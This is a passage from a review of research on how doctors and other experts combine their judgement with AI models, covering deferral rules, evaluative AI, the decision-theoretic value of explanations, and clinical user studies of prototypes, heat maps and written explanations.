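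A model can also process every case before any person sees it, settle some alone and send the rest to an expert. In "learning to defer", the developer trains the model to decide which cases to pass on, using past cases for which both the expert's answer and the correct answer are known. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the model should pass on a case *x* when

P(expert is right | *x*) − *c* > P(model is right | *x*),

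where *c* is the cost of the expert's time, measured in correct answers.

Take again the 100 cases on which the expert gets 70 right and the model 80. Suppose 60 of them are clear and 40 unclear:

| | Clear (60) | Unclear (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Model right | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Model on clear cases, expert on unclear | 57 | 28 | 85 |

Dividing the cases this way results in 85 correct answers, more than either the model or the expert would get alone, and the expert reads only 40 cases. On the unclear cases, the expert is right 70% of the time and the model 57.5%, a difference of 0.125. If *c* is higher than that, the rule gives every case to the model. The method depends on the expert and the model being good at different cases, and a developer can train a model with this in mind. Everett and colleagues describe an earlier breast cancer project that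 trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to decide when to consult them.

The rule can fail if the expert's accuracy changes. An expert who reads only difficult cases may get tired, or lose the sense of what a normal case looks like. A hospital also needs many records to estimate accuracy separately for different kinds of case, and perhaps for different experts.

When a model settles some cases alone, no expert reads its explanations of them, so interpretability mainly helps the people who approve the deferral rule, which determines which cases go to an expert. For example, a rule learned from the pneumonia records could have let the model settle the cases of asthmatics, keeping them away from the doctors whose treatment had made their risk look low. With an additive model, the hospital could notice the asthma term and require a doctor to see every asthmatic.

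A safer division of work is for the model only to change the order in which experts see cases, or to draw their attention to part of a recording. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 20 of them on screening and triage. One triage system was designed to speed up the transfer of stroke patients between hospitals. In another study, a program compressed about an hour of a newborn's EEG into roughly five seconds of sound. People who listened to it could tell whether the recording contained a seizure about as accurately as experienced specialists who read the full EEG. If an expert still reviews every case, a ranking mistake delays a patient's review but doesn't prevent it.

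### Evidence for and against the expert's own ideas

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that advice tends to fix the expert's attention on one answer, whether the program shows it immediately or after a delay. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the program need not recommend anything. It may first narrow down the possible diagnoses. The expert then chooses one to test, sees the evidence for and against it, does the same with others and decides. In his example of a skin lesion, the program reduces seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and itching and an asymmetric shape as evidence against it.

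Miller supports this with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Le and colleagues turn the proposal into a calculation. The weight of evidence that a finding gives a diagnosis is

log [P(finding | this diagnosis) / P(finding | any other diagnosis)].

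A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. In the invented case, 90% of epileptic seizures involve jerking limbs, compared with an average of 45% for the other two causes, so jerking gives epilepsy a weight of log(0.90/0.45) = 0.7. The full table is:

| Finding | Epileptic seizure | Faint | Psychogenic seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale beforehand | −1.3 | +1.8 | −1.3 |
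| Jerking limbs | +0.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Clear-headed within a minute | −1.7 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **−2.3** | **+1.9** | **−1.3** |

The neurologist selects "epileptic seizure" and sees only that column. The strongest evidence against a seizure is the quick recovery, so she phones the friend. The friend had gone for help, and the man was already awake when he came back. So she gives this finding a weight of zero, and the totals become −0.6, +0.9 and −1.3. A faint is still the most likely cause, but the model's probability of epilepsy has risen from 6% to 27%, and she orders an EEG.

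The expert could have found the same weak point in the other arrangements, since the percentages were on the screen, but in this one, looking for evidence against her idea is part of the procedure.

Miller groups interpretable models with aids that recommend an answer, because users have to work out the alternatives for themselves. This fits a checklist that produces a single total, but a naive Bayes model calculates the evidence for every diagnosis, so whether it recommends one depends on the display. Interpretable models also have an advantage when the display presents evidence instead of a recommendation, because the evidence shown is what the model actually uses. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends this approach to photographs of skin lesions by calculating weights of evidence for concepts found in the image.

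Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 online participants, who used a naive Bayes model to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence for all prices |
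|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score, which penalises confident errors, was significantly better in the group that saw the evidence for all prices. Merely hiding the prediction did not help, probably because people could not tell which price the evidence referred to.

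However, the model was wrong on half of the 12 houses, which favours any display that makes people follow the model less. Compared with showing the prediction, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with right ones by about 7. If those rates stayed the same with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, people would lose more correct answers than they could gain. They might well behave differently with a better model, but the experiment can't show whether they would. The evidence can also mislead people. For one expensive house, it pointed to a medium price, and all the participants in a follow-up study chose medium.

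Evidence from specialists is less direct. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians about two minutes per case to decide whether simulated patients needed blood or brain surgery. The clinicians decided with no AI, with a simulated AI that organised the patient's information, or with one that also added a recommendation at the end. Organised information alone did not significantly improve decisions over no AI. With the recommendation added, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, but did not differ significantly from the odds with organised information alone.

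The recommendation probably explains only part of that improvement. Clinicians often settled on an answer while they were still listening to the case, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that later showed a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases that showed information alone, although the display had been the same up to that point. Only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared.

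*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) used the same three diagnoses as the invented case. Eight specialists from two hospitals rated explanations for ten real patients. One type of explanation gave reasons for the predicted diagnosis, another described what would have changed it, and a third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives. The third type is the closest to evaluative AI. The study collected the doctors' opinions of the explanations and did not vary whether the doctor or the model went first.

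The model was a Bayesian network, which links risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities and can be interpretable. But the team explained it with post-hoc methods, including LIME. When LIME picked a finding that the medical experts had not listed as relevant, the team replaced it with a less important finding that the experts had listed. This makes the explanation sound more medical but makes it less faithful to the model, and it could hide the kind of mistake a doctor should see.

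In interviews and observations reported in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians used pieces of information from AI to interpret measurements and to form and test treatment plans, although some resisted the idea. This suggests that evaluative AI suits how some doctors work, but not that it helps them make better decisions.

### Several models at once

An expert can also see the case, give a first answer, read the predictions of several models and then decide. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with five such models this rises to 84%. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

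In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 online workers in Japan predict people's incomes, new arrests or interest in a second date, with advice from one, three or five decision trees. Each tree was right on 35 of 50 cases. With three trees instead of one, the workers' accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for incomes and from 64% to 68% for dates. It did not improve significantly for arrests, and five trees were not significantly better than one on any task.

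Agreement among the trees strongly affected how people responded. These are the results for incomes with three trees, for cases where the participant had first disagreed with the majority:

| | All three trees agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct majority (*f*) | 90% | 46% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority (*h*) | 21% | 60% |

For someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, *f* and *h* add to 100%. Here the sums are 111% and 106%, so agreement mostly made people follow the majority more often and hardly helped them recognise when it was wrong. Agreement was still a useful signal, because a unanimous panel was right more often than a divided one. When five trees split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and people became less confident on incomes and arrests.

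The participants read explanations that GPT-4o had written from SHAP values. They did not see the decision trees themselves, which were short enough to interpret. If they had, they might have noticed that two of the trees tested nearly the same conditions, so their agreement was weaker evidence. The house-price experiment is the only one on these arrangements in which people saw an interpretable model's actual calculation.

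### Time, effort and responsibility

Asking experts to do more before they see an answer did not always take much longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors took about ten and a half minutes per case with the AI first and eleven and a half with the AI second, and the difference was not significant. After the team removed six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the second figure rose to about 12 minutes and the difference became significant. Participants in the house-price experiment took about 18 minutes whichever display they saw. Still, Miller recommends evaluative AI only for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where the expert has time to explore. In the trauma experiment, clinicians moved on before the recommendation appeared in about a third of the decisions where it would have been correct.

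These times don't include some of the extra work. Strong and colleagues note that clinicians also have to check outputs, deal with false alarms, settle disagreements and document their reasons. Specialists in medical records, for instance, treated automatically generated billing codes as a draft that they had to correct and take responsibility for.

People may dislike the designs that best protect them from an AI's mistakes. In the experiment on meals, participants found cognitive forcing more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation to the effort of weighing evidence. But the doctors in the GPT-4 trial were enthusiastic whichever order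 they used, and about 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so other doctors may be less enthusiastic.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Some trauma clinicians feared that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences, and one trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice could add to these fears, because it leaves a record of any correct diagnosis they abandoned or correct warning they rejected. The same record would help a hospital find out whether the aid causes errors.

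Strong and colleagues found 13 papers that leave responsibility with the clinician. Two others point out that developers, vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. Holding the clinician responsible is hardest to defend when the model decides alone, because no clinician has seen the case. Whoever approved the rule for which cases go to a clinician has then in effect made the decision, and an interpretable rule would at least let them see which patients it keeps from a doctor.

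## Theory: what an explanation can add to a prediction

Few of the experiments on dividing the work compared a prediction with reasons to the same prediction without them, so they provide little evidence of what the reasons added. Before running an experiment, researchers can use decision theory to calculate the most that an explanation could add.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as information whose value is how much it improves decisions. The decision-maker has a choice of actions, a payoff for each action in each possible state of the world, a prior (how likely each state is before any evidence), and signals, such as a patient's record and a model's prediction. In the paper's medical example, a physician gets a payoff of 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds none, and 0.5 for not doing one. A biopsy is therefore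 the better choice when the probability of disease is above 50%.

A perfect reasoner knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This reasoner's average payoff is

*R*(*V*) = E*ᵥ*[max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*]].

Here *V* stands for the available signals and *v* for their values in one case, *a* is the action, *s* is the true state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff. The inner E averages the payoff over the states that are still possible given *v*, "max" picks the best action, and the outer E averages over all cases. With no signals, the reasoner has to take the same action every time and gets *R*(∅). If *X* is the information about the case, *Ŷ* the model's prediction and *Z* the explanation, then the explanation is worth

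*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) − *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that this difference is zero. The explanation is computed from the case and the prediction, so it can't add any information about the patient to them. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal never makes it more useful to a perfect reasoner. The result applies to SHAP values, heat maps and the ticked items of a checklist, whether or not they are faithful. By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who sees all the model's inputs.

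The conditions of the proof often do not hold in hospitals. The treating teams in Texas received a 2HELPS2B total without reading the EEG, so a list of the ticked items would have given them new information. And no neurologist knows exactly how often each finding goes with a seizure. Neurologists can learn some of this from the published 2HELPS2B points, but they learn it from the whole model rather than from an explanation of one case.

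Where the conditions do hold, expecting an explanation to help means assuming that people miss or misuse information they already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this can happen. Someone may read the case imperfectly, and an explanation may make the same information easier to take in. Someone may also have the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and may do better by checking whether the model's reasons fit what they know. A person who knows nothing about how the inputs or predictions relate to the outcome can't use either kind of help and needs a direct statement, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

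### An overlooked finding

Suppose a doctor has to decide for each of 100 patients whether to continue an EEG recording or stop it. She gets one point for continuing when a seizure is coming and one for stopping when none is. Two findings matter, an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic bursts in the trace:

| Earlier seizure | Bursts | Patients | Will have a seizure | Better decision | Correct decisions |
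|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 5 | Stop | 20 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 10 | Stop | 15 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 15 | Continue | 15 |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 20 | Continue | 20 |

A perfect reasoner who sees both findings makes 70 correct decisions. The doctor has the same record and trace but overlooks the bursts, so she decides from the history alone. She stops for the 50 patients without an earlier seizure, continues for the other 50, and makes 60 correct decisions.

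The model uses both findings, but its automatic detector misreads the bursts in one patient out of five in every row. The model recommends continuing whenever it detects bursts. Its recommendations are right for 56 of the 80 patients whose bursts it reads correctly and for six of the other 20, or 62 in all. If the doctor sees only the recommendation, the best she can do is follow it every time, which also gets 62 right.

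If the screen also shows that the recommendation depends on the bursts, she can look at the trace herself. If she reads it correctly, she makes 70 correct decisions, more than she or the model makes alone. The explanation has added eight correct decisions to the bare prediction, although a perfect reasoner would have made all 70 without any model. If she accepts the model's reading of the bursts without checking the trace, she still makes 62.

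Screen layout matters too. If the screen shows bursts only when the model has detected them, she can correct false detections but not missed bursts, and gets 66. A checklist that also shows the unticked items would let her find both kinds of error.

### Pointing people to what they miss

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a similar situation with 421 online participants. Working alone, each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised the estimates with a model's help. The researchers disguised two informative inputs, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials and finish, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values. One model used all six inputs, and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the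 first model's inputs to make the two models about equally accurate.

Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with certain inputs highlighted. To choose the highlights, the researchers had collected unaided estimates from other people and calculated where the model's inputs supplied information that those estimates lacked. With the six-input model, the participants' average error fell by these amounts:

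| Shown with the prediction | Fall in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 |
| SHAP values and highlights | 6.94 |

Ordinary SHAP values added nothing to the prediction, while the highlights added about one point. With the four-input model, which used less information that people had overlooked, the highlighted version lowered the error by 5.31 points. That model's average reduction across all three displays was 5.96, so the highlights may have done harm. The researchers had also built the gap in people's knowledge into the task, whereas a hospital would first have to find out what its doctors overlook.

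If *A* is the decision people make without the explanation and *X* is the case information, the most they could still gain from using *X* better is *R*(*A*, *X*) − *R*(*A*). In a house-price example by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, three inputs could in principle cut the error by 24.2 percentage points. They could cut it by only 9 points for a reasoner who already had people's own estimates, because those estimates reflected much of the same information.

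Guo, Wu and colleagues made similar calculations for chest X-rays and for deepfakes, which are videos altered by AI. Radiologists' reports contained information about heart problems that five image models missed, and vice versa. For the videos, the model's predictions captured about 65% of the available information. People's judgements captured about 15% unaided and only about 30% after they saw the predictions, so they left much of the model's information unused. They also made too little use of flickering faces, which an explanation could have pointed out.

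### Two text experiments, re-examined

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell whether people have become better at judging when to follow a model or have only been persuaded to follow it more often. It compares them with two perfect reasoners. The first chooses between the person's initial answer and the model's. The second must follow the model as often as the people did, but can choose the best cases for doing so.

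In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the expert scored 79 with advice, out of a possible 90. The expert and the model disagreed on 30 cases, and the expert followed the model on 21 of them, 15 times correctly. Someone who also followed the model 21 times but chose the best cases would follow all 20 of its correct answers and one wrong one, and would score 89. So the expert lost one of the 11 points by following the model too often and the other ten by following it in the wrong cases.

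The researchers applied this method to an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants did better when the prediction came with a heat map of important words than when it came alone. But the model was so much more accurate than the participants that even a perfect reasoner would gain little by sometimes choosing a participant's answer over the model's. This left almost no room for complementary performance, so anything that made people follow the model more often was likely to raise their scores. Even with a heat map of randomly chosen words, participants scored higher than with the prediction alone, so at least part of the benefit probably came from persuasion.

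Telling people the model's accuracy worked better than showing them the heat map. Both groups lost about as much from following the model too often or too rarely, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the accuracy figure, unlike a heat map, gives people information about how predictions relate to the truth.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. On both tasks, people and model together did better than either alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve the results. The re-analysis covers the law questions, on which a perfect reasoner could have scored far higher than the participants did.

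In the study by Bansal and colleagues, nearly all the loss in performance came from people following the model on the wrong questions, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had failed because they made people over-rely on the model. People did follow it too often, but that accounted for very little of the loss. When a model and a person are about equally accurate, following the model more often gains little, so a useful explanation has to help the person tell when to follow it.

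These estimates of what a perfect reasoner could achieve tend to be too high, because each text is unique and the calculation can treat its correct answer as known. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and their conclusions held. The high estimates also make the finding about hotel reviews more convincing, because there was little to gain even according to them.

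### Can the expert check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In its main example, a program reports that a maze has a path to the exit and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can trace the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. The person accepts the valid paths and spends time only on the remaining mazes. This can help even if the program is less accurate than the person.

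Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations let people verify the prediction in five, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the prediction and a confidence score without an explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves and already knew the results. The five tasks where people could verify the prediction also involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. None required a forecast of an uncertain event, so the type of task may explain some of the difference.

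On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. An argument that a person can check is useful even if the model reached its answer another way. The exact weights of a large linear model are a faithful explanation, but they are impractical to check. This challenges one of Rudin's main reasons for preferring interpretable models. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time how a model tends to behave and help developers find faults.

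A neurologist can easily check how a scoring system reached its result. She can look for each item in the trace, redo the sum and confirm that a 2HELPS2B score of 3 means a 50% risk. No explanation would let her verify whether the patient will have a seizure, because findings that indicate a 50% risk leave the outcome open.

Prototypes come closer to the maze example, since ProtoPMed-EEG labels a pattern that is already visible in the recording, and the neurologist can compare the new trace with a stored one. But a match does little to confirm the prediction in borderline cases, about which experts often disagree, and nothing if the traces are similar only in the network's internal representation. In the experiment on everyday images that Fok and Weld list, neither prototypes nor heat maps produced complementary performance.

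How much a heat map helps depends on what it highlights. If it leads a radiologist to a hairline fracture she had missed but can now recognise, it works much like the drawn path. Usually it can only raise doubts. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer prediction based on an artefact outside the lung, which is a good reason to distrust the model. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the radiologist still has to read the scan from the beginning. Models also make mistakes for plausible reasons. In another of their examples, a program highlights a film review's praise for the special effects and classifies the review as positive, although the critic ends by calling the film terrible.

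Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that people can benefit from explanations that don't reveal whether the answer is right, provided the explanations connect with what those people know about the inputs. The house-price experiment is some evidence for this. "Feature Y" meant nothing to the participants, so highlighting it could hardly help them verify a price, yet their estimates improved. However, the reported improvement is over their own first estimates, and Fok and Weld are mainly concerned with whether a person and a model together do better than either alone.

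The 100 EEG patients are a stronger counterexample, although they are invented. Nobody can verify that a seizure is coming, but the doctor can verify one of the model's inputs. As a result, the two together make 70 correct decisions, while the doctor alone makes 60 and the model alone makes 62. Fok and Weld might call this partial verification, since they treat verification as a matter of degree. Their claim would then be more plausible but weaker, because the explanation would only have to give the expert something to check, which need not be the answer. Checklists and named concepts do well by this standard, because an expert can compare each item with the patient.

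### What participants are not told

Some of the disappointing results may also come from how researchers set up their experiments. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out a better one. The participant needs to know the possible actions and outcomes, how the researchers will score the decisions, and enough about how the evidence relates to the outcome.

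They describe a hypothetical experiment in which people decide whether to book flights, using a model that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights run late. Suppose it is right on 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If one flight in ten runs late, only 31% of the model's predicted delays happen, so a participant should book even when it predicts a delay. If half of all flights run late, 80% of the predicted delays happen, and the participant should not book. The participants also see a confidence figure for each prediction, but its description is ambiguous. Someone who guesses the wrong rate of delays may follow the model too often or too rarely, even if their reasoning is sound.

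Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to meet the standard in at least one condition, and seven did so in every condition. Four reports were too vague to judge. Experimenters often told participants how accurate the model had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

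The critique has limits, which Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If people randomly assigned to see an explanation do better than people who see only the prediction, then the explanation caused the improvement in that experiment, however little the participants knew. But the researchers can't conclude that the people who saw only the prediction reasoned badly. A poor score could reflect wrong beliefs about base rates, a failure to take in the evidence, a failure to update on it properly, or a poor choice at the end. An explanation mainly helps people take in the evidence and update on it, while a sentence about base rates or the model's accuracy may be enough to correct wrong beliefs about base rates.

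Specialists bring more knowledge to an experiment than online participants do, but it may be knowledge of different patients. A neurologist used to finding seizures in one recording out of eight will probably expect too few in a test set where half the recordings contain one, so her estimates could lose points even if they would be right for her own hospital. Telling her the rate at the start would solve this, and telling her the correct answer after each case might too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations were associated with better results in experiments that gave such feedback.

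## Experiments with specialists

Whether an explanation helps depends on what people overlook or misjudge without it, so results from online participants may not carry over to professionals. But professionals are hard to recruit, so many experiments with them are small. Some also lack a prediction-only condition.

### Prototype models for EEGs and fetal scans

Barnett and colleagues had eight clinical staff test ProtoPMed-EEG, a model that classifies EEGs by their similarity to stored recordings. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology. After basic training, each participant classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without. Whether they used the model first or second was random. With the model, they saw a bar chart of its predictions and a similar stored recording next to the new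 one.

Average accuracy rose from 47% without the model to 71% with it, and all eight participants improved. The average time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds. Participants agreed with one another on 62% of recordings, up from 47%.

Because the order was random, practice is unlikely to explain a gain of 24 points. But the stored recordings may have contributed little to it, and the experiment can't rule this out because no group saw the bar chart alone. Someone who knew almost nothing about EEGs could have done well by choosing the answer with the tallest bar.

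Five of the 13 people invited did not complete the study. People who found the model confusing may have been more likely to drop out, although Barnett and colleagues report similar dropout in both sessions. None of the eight who finished specialised in reading EEGs. Barnett and colleagues consider them typical of the intended users, such as intensive care nurses and doctors in hospitals without a neurologist on call. A neurologist who already recognises most of these patterns has less to gain from the model.

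The recordings were also easier than those in ordinary practice, because Barnett and colleagues picked ones on which expert raters largely agreed. This left out many of the borderline cases where help would be most useful. The test had equal numbers of each pattern, unlike the recordings from the second hospital.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model's estimates both with and without explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head in three stages, with 65 images in each. They first worked alone. At least a day later they also saw the model's estimate, and at least a day after that they saw the estimate with its explanation. The model, an adaptation of ProtoPNet, gives an age range, usually about two weeks wide, and its screen shows four prototypes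 that account for 80% of its reasoning on average.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinician with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinician with estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate reduced the error by 7.8 days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. The individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues list give a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone saw the explanation last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

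Individual results varied widely around the average. With the explanation, six clinicians improved and four got worse, with changes in error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One of the two who improved most had agreed with the model's range on 49% of images before seeing explanations and agreed on 98% afterwards. Since the model was far more accurate than the clinicians, agreeing with it more often would lower the error even without better judgement. Another clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

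Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance with the "weight of advice":

(first estimate − revised estimate)/(first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first says 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and the sonographer changes to 27, the weight is 3/4. The average weight was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation. The researchers also measured how often people moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or didn't when it was further away. This happened 66% of the time without the explanation and 69% with it. Neither difference was significant.

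Some of the matches seem to have been poor. One sonographer wrote that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", much as EEG experts often rejected the matches of a plain prototype network. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose error had fallen. But neither experience nor earlier opinion of AI predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not easily have decided in advance which clinicians should see the explanations.

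### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Larger experiments have tested explanations of opaque models. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two, one at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and one with radiologists in the United States. The 48 factory workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the model's score from 0 to 100 but were not told how accurate the model was. A random half of each group also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

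Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images. With this measure, people can't score well by calling every image normal, even though only 14% of the images are abnormal.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, heat map added | X-rays, score only | X-rays, heat map added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
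| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat map significantly improved balanced accuracy in both experiments and did not slow people down. It made factory workers better at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones. With heat maps, 73% of them did better than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help people tell good advice from bad, but judging by its reported rates, the model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards.

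The X-ray result looks more like persuasion. Radiologists with heat maps followed the model more often when it was right and somewhat more often when it was wrong. Because the model was right on about 45 of the 50 scans, this raised their scores. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. Telling them the model was right on nine scans out of ten might have had a similar effect.

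The difference may come from how easily people could check the highlighted area. A worker who compares the right spot with the faultless board can see that a component is missing, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may still be ambiguous after the radiologist has found it. Laypeople recruited online gained 6.3 points from heat maps on the factory task, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7, so using the heat map seems to have required little expertise.

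Other experiments on medical images have found less benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

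Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, even found lower accuracy with some explanations. They asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. With the model's classification alone, the clinicians were correct about 74% of the time, and adding the probability of each class made almost no difference. When the screen also marked the estimated location of the tumour, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower. A version that also distinguished between more and less certain locations led to about the same low accuracy and took longer to use.

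Each clinician saw ten images per condition, so a loss of 7 points is less than one image per person. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, so fatigue could have caused the loss, as could a slightly harder set of images. The result is only weak evidence that marking the tumour lowers accuracy, though it is a reason not to assume that more information is better. Clinicians were still more accurate with every version of the aid than without it.

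### Written explanations and the effect of expertise

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map but may also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such text with other explanations and with advice that gave only a prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

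In the part of the study with doctors, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. An image model suggested a diagnosis that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

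Without help, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. Prediction-only advice raised this by 25.8 points, and advice with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. On average, clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, as Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports, but chance could have produced the difference. The interval does make it unlikely that adding a written explanation to the prediction helped physicians much.

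Physicians who saw the explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist, though the experiment did not include that decision.

The same study asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. They were right on 70% of images alone and 76% with AI. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points, depending on what they saw:

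| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would happen if they persuaded people without improving their judgement. Compared with the prediction and its confidence, the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the advice was correct and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. It helped overall because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the written explanation would do more harm than good once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

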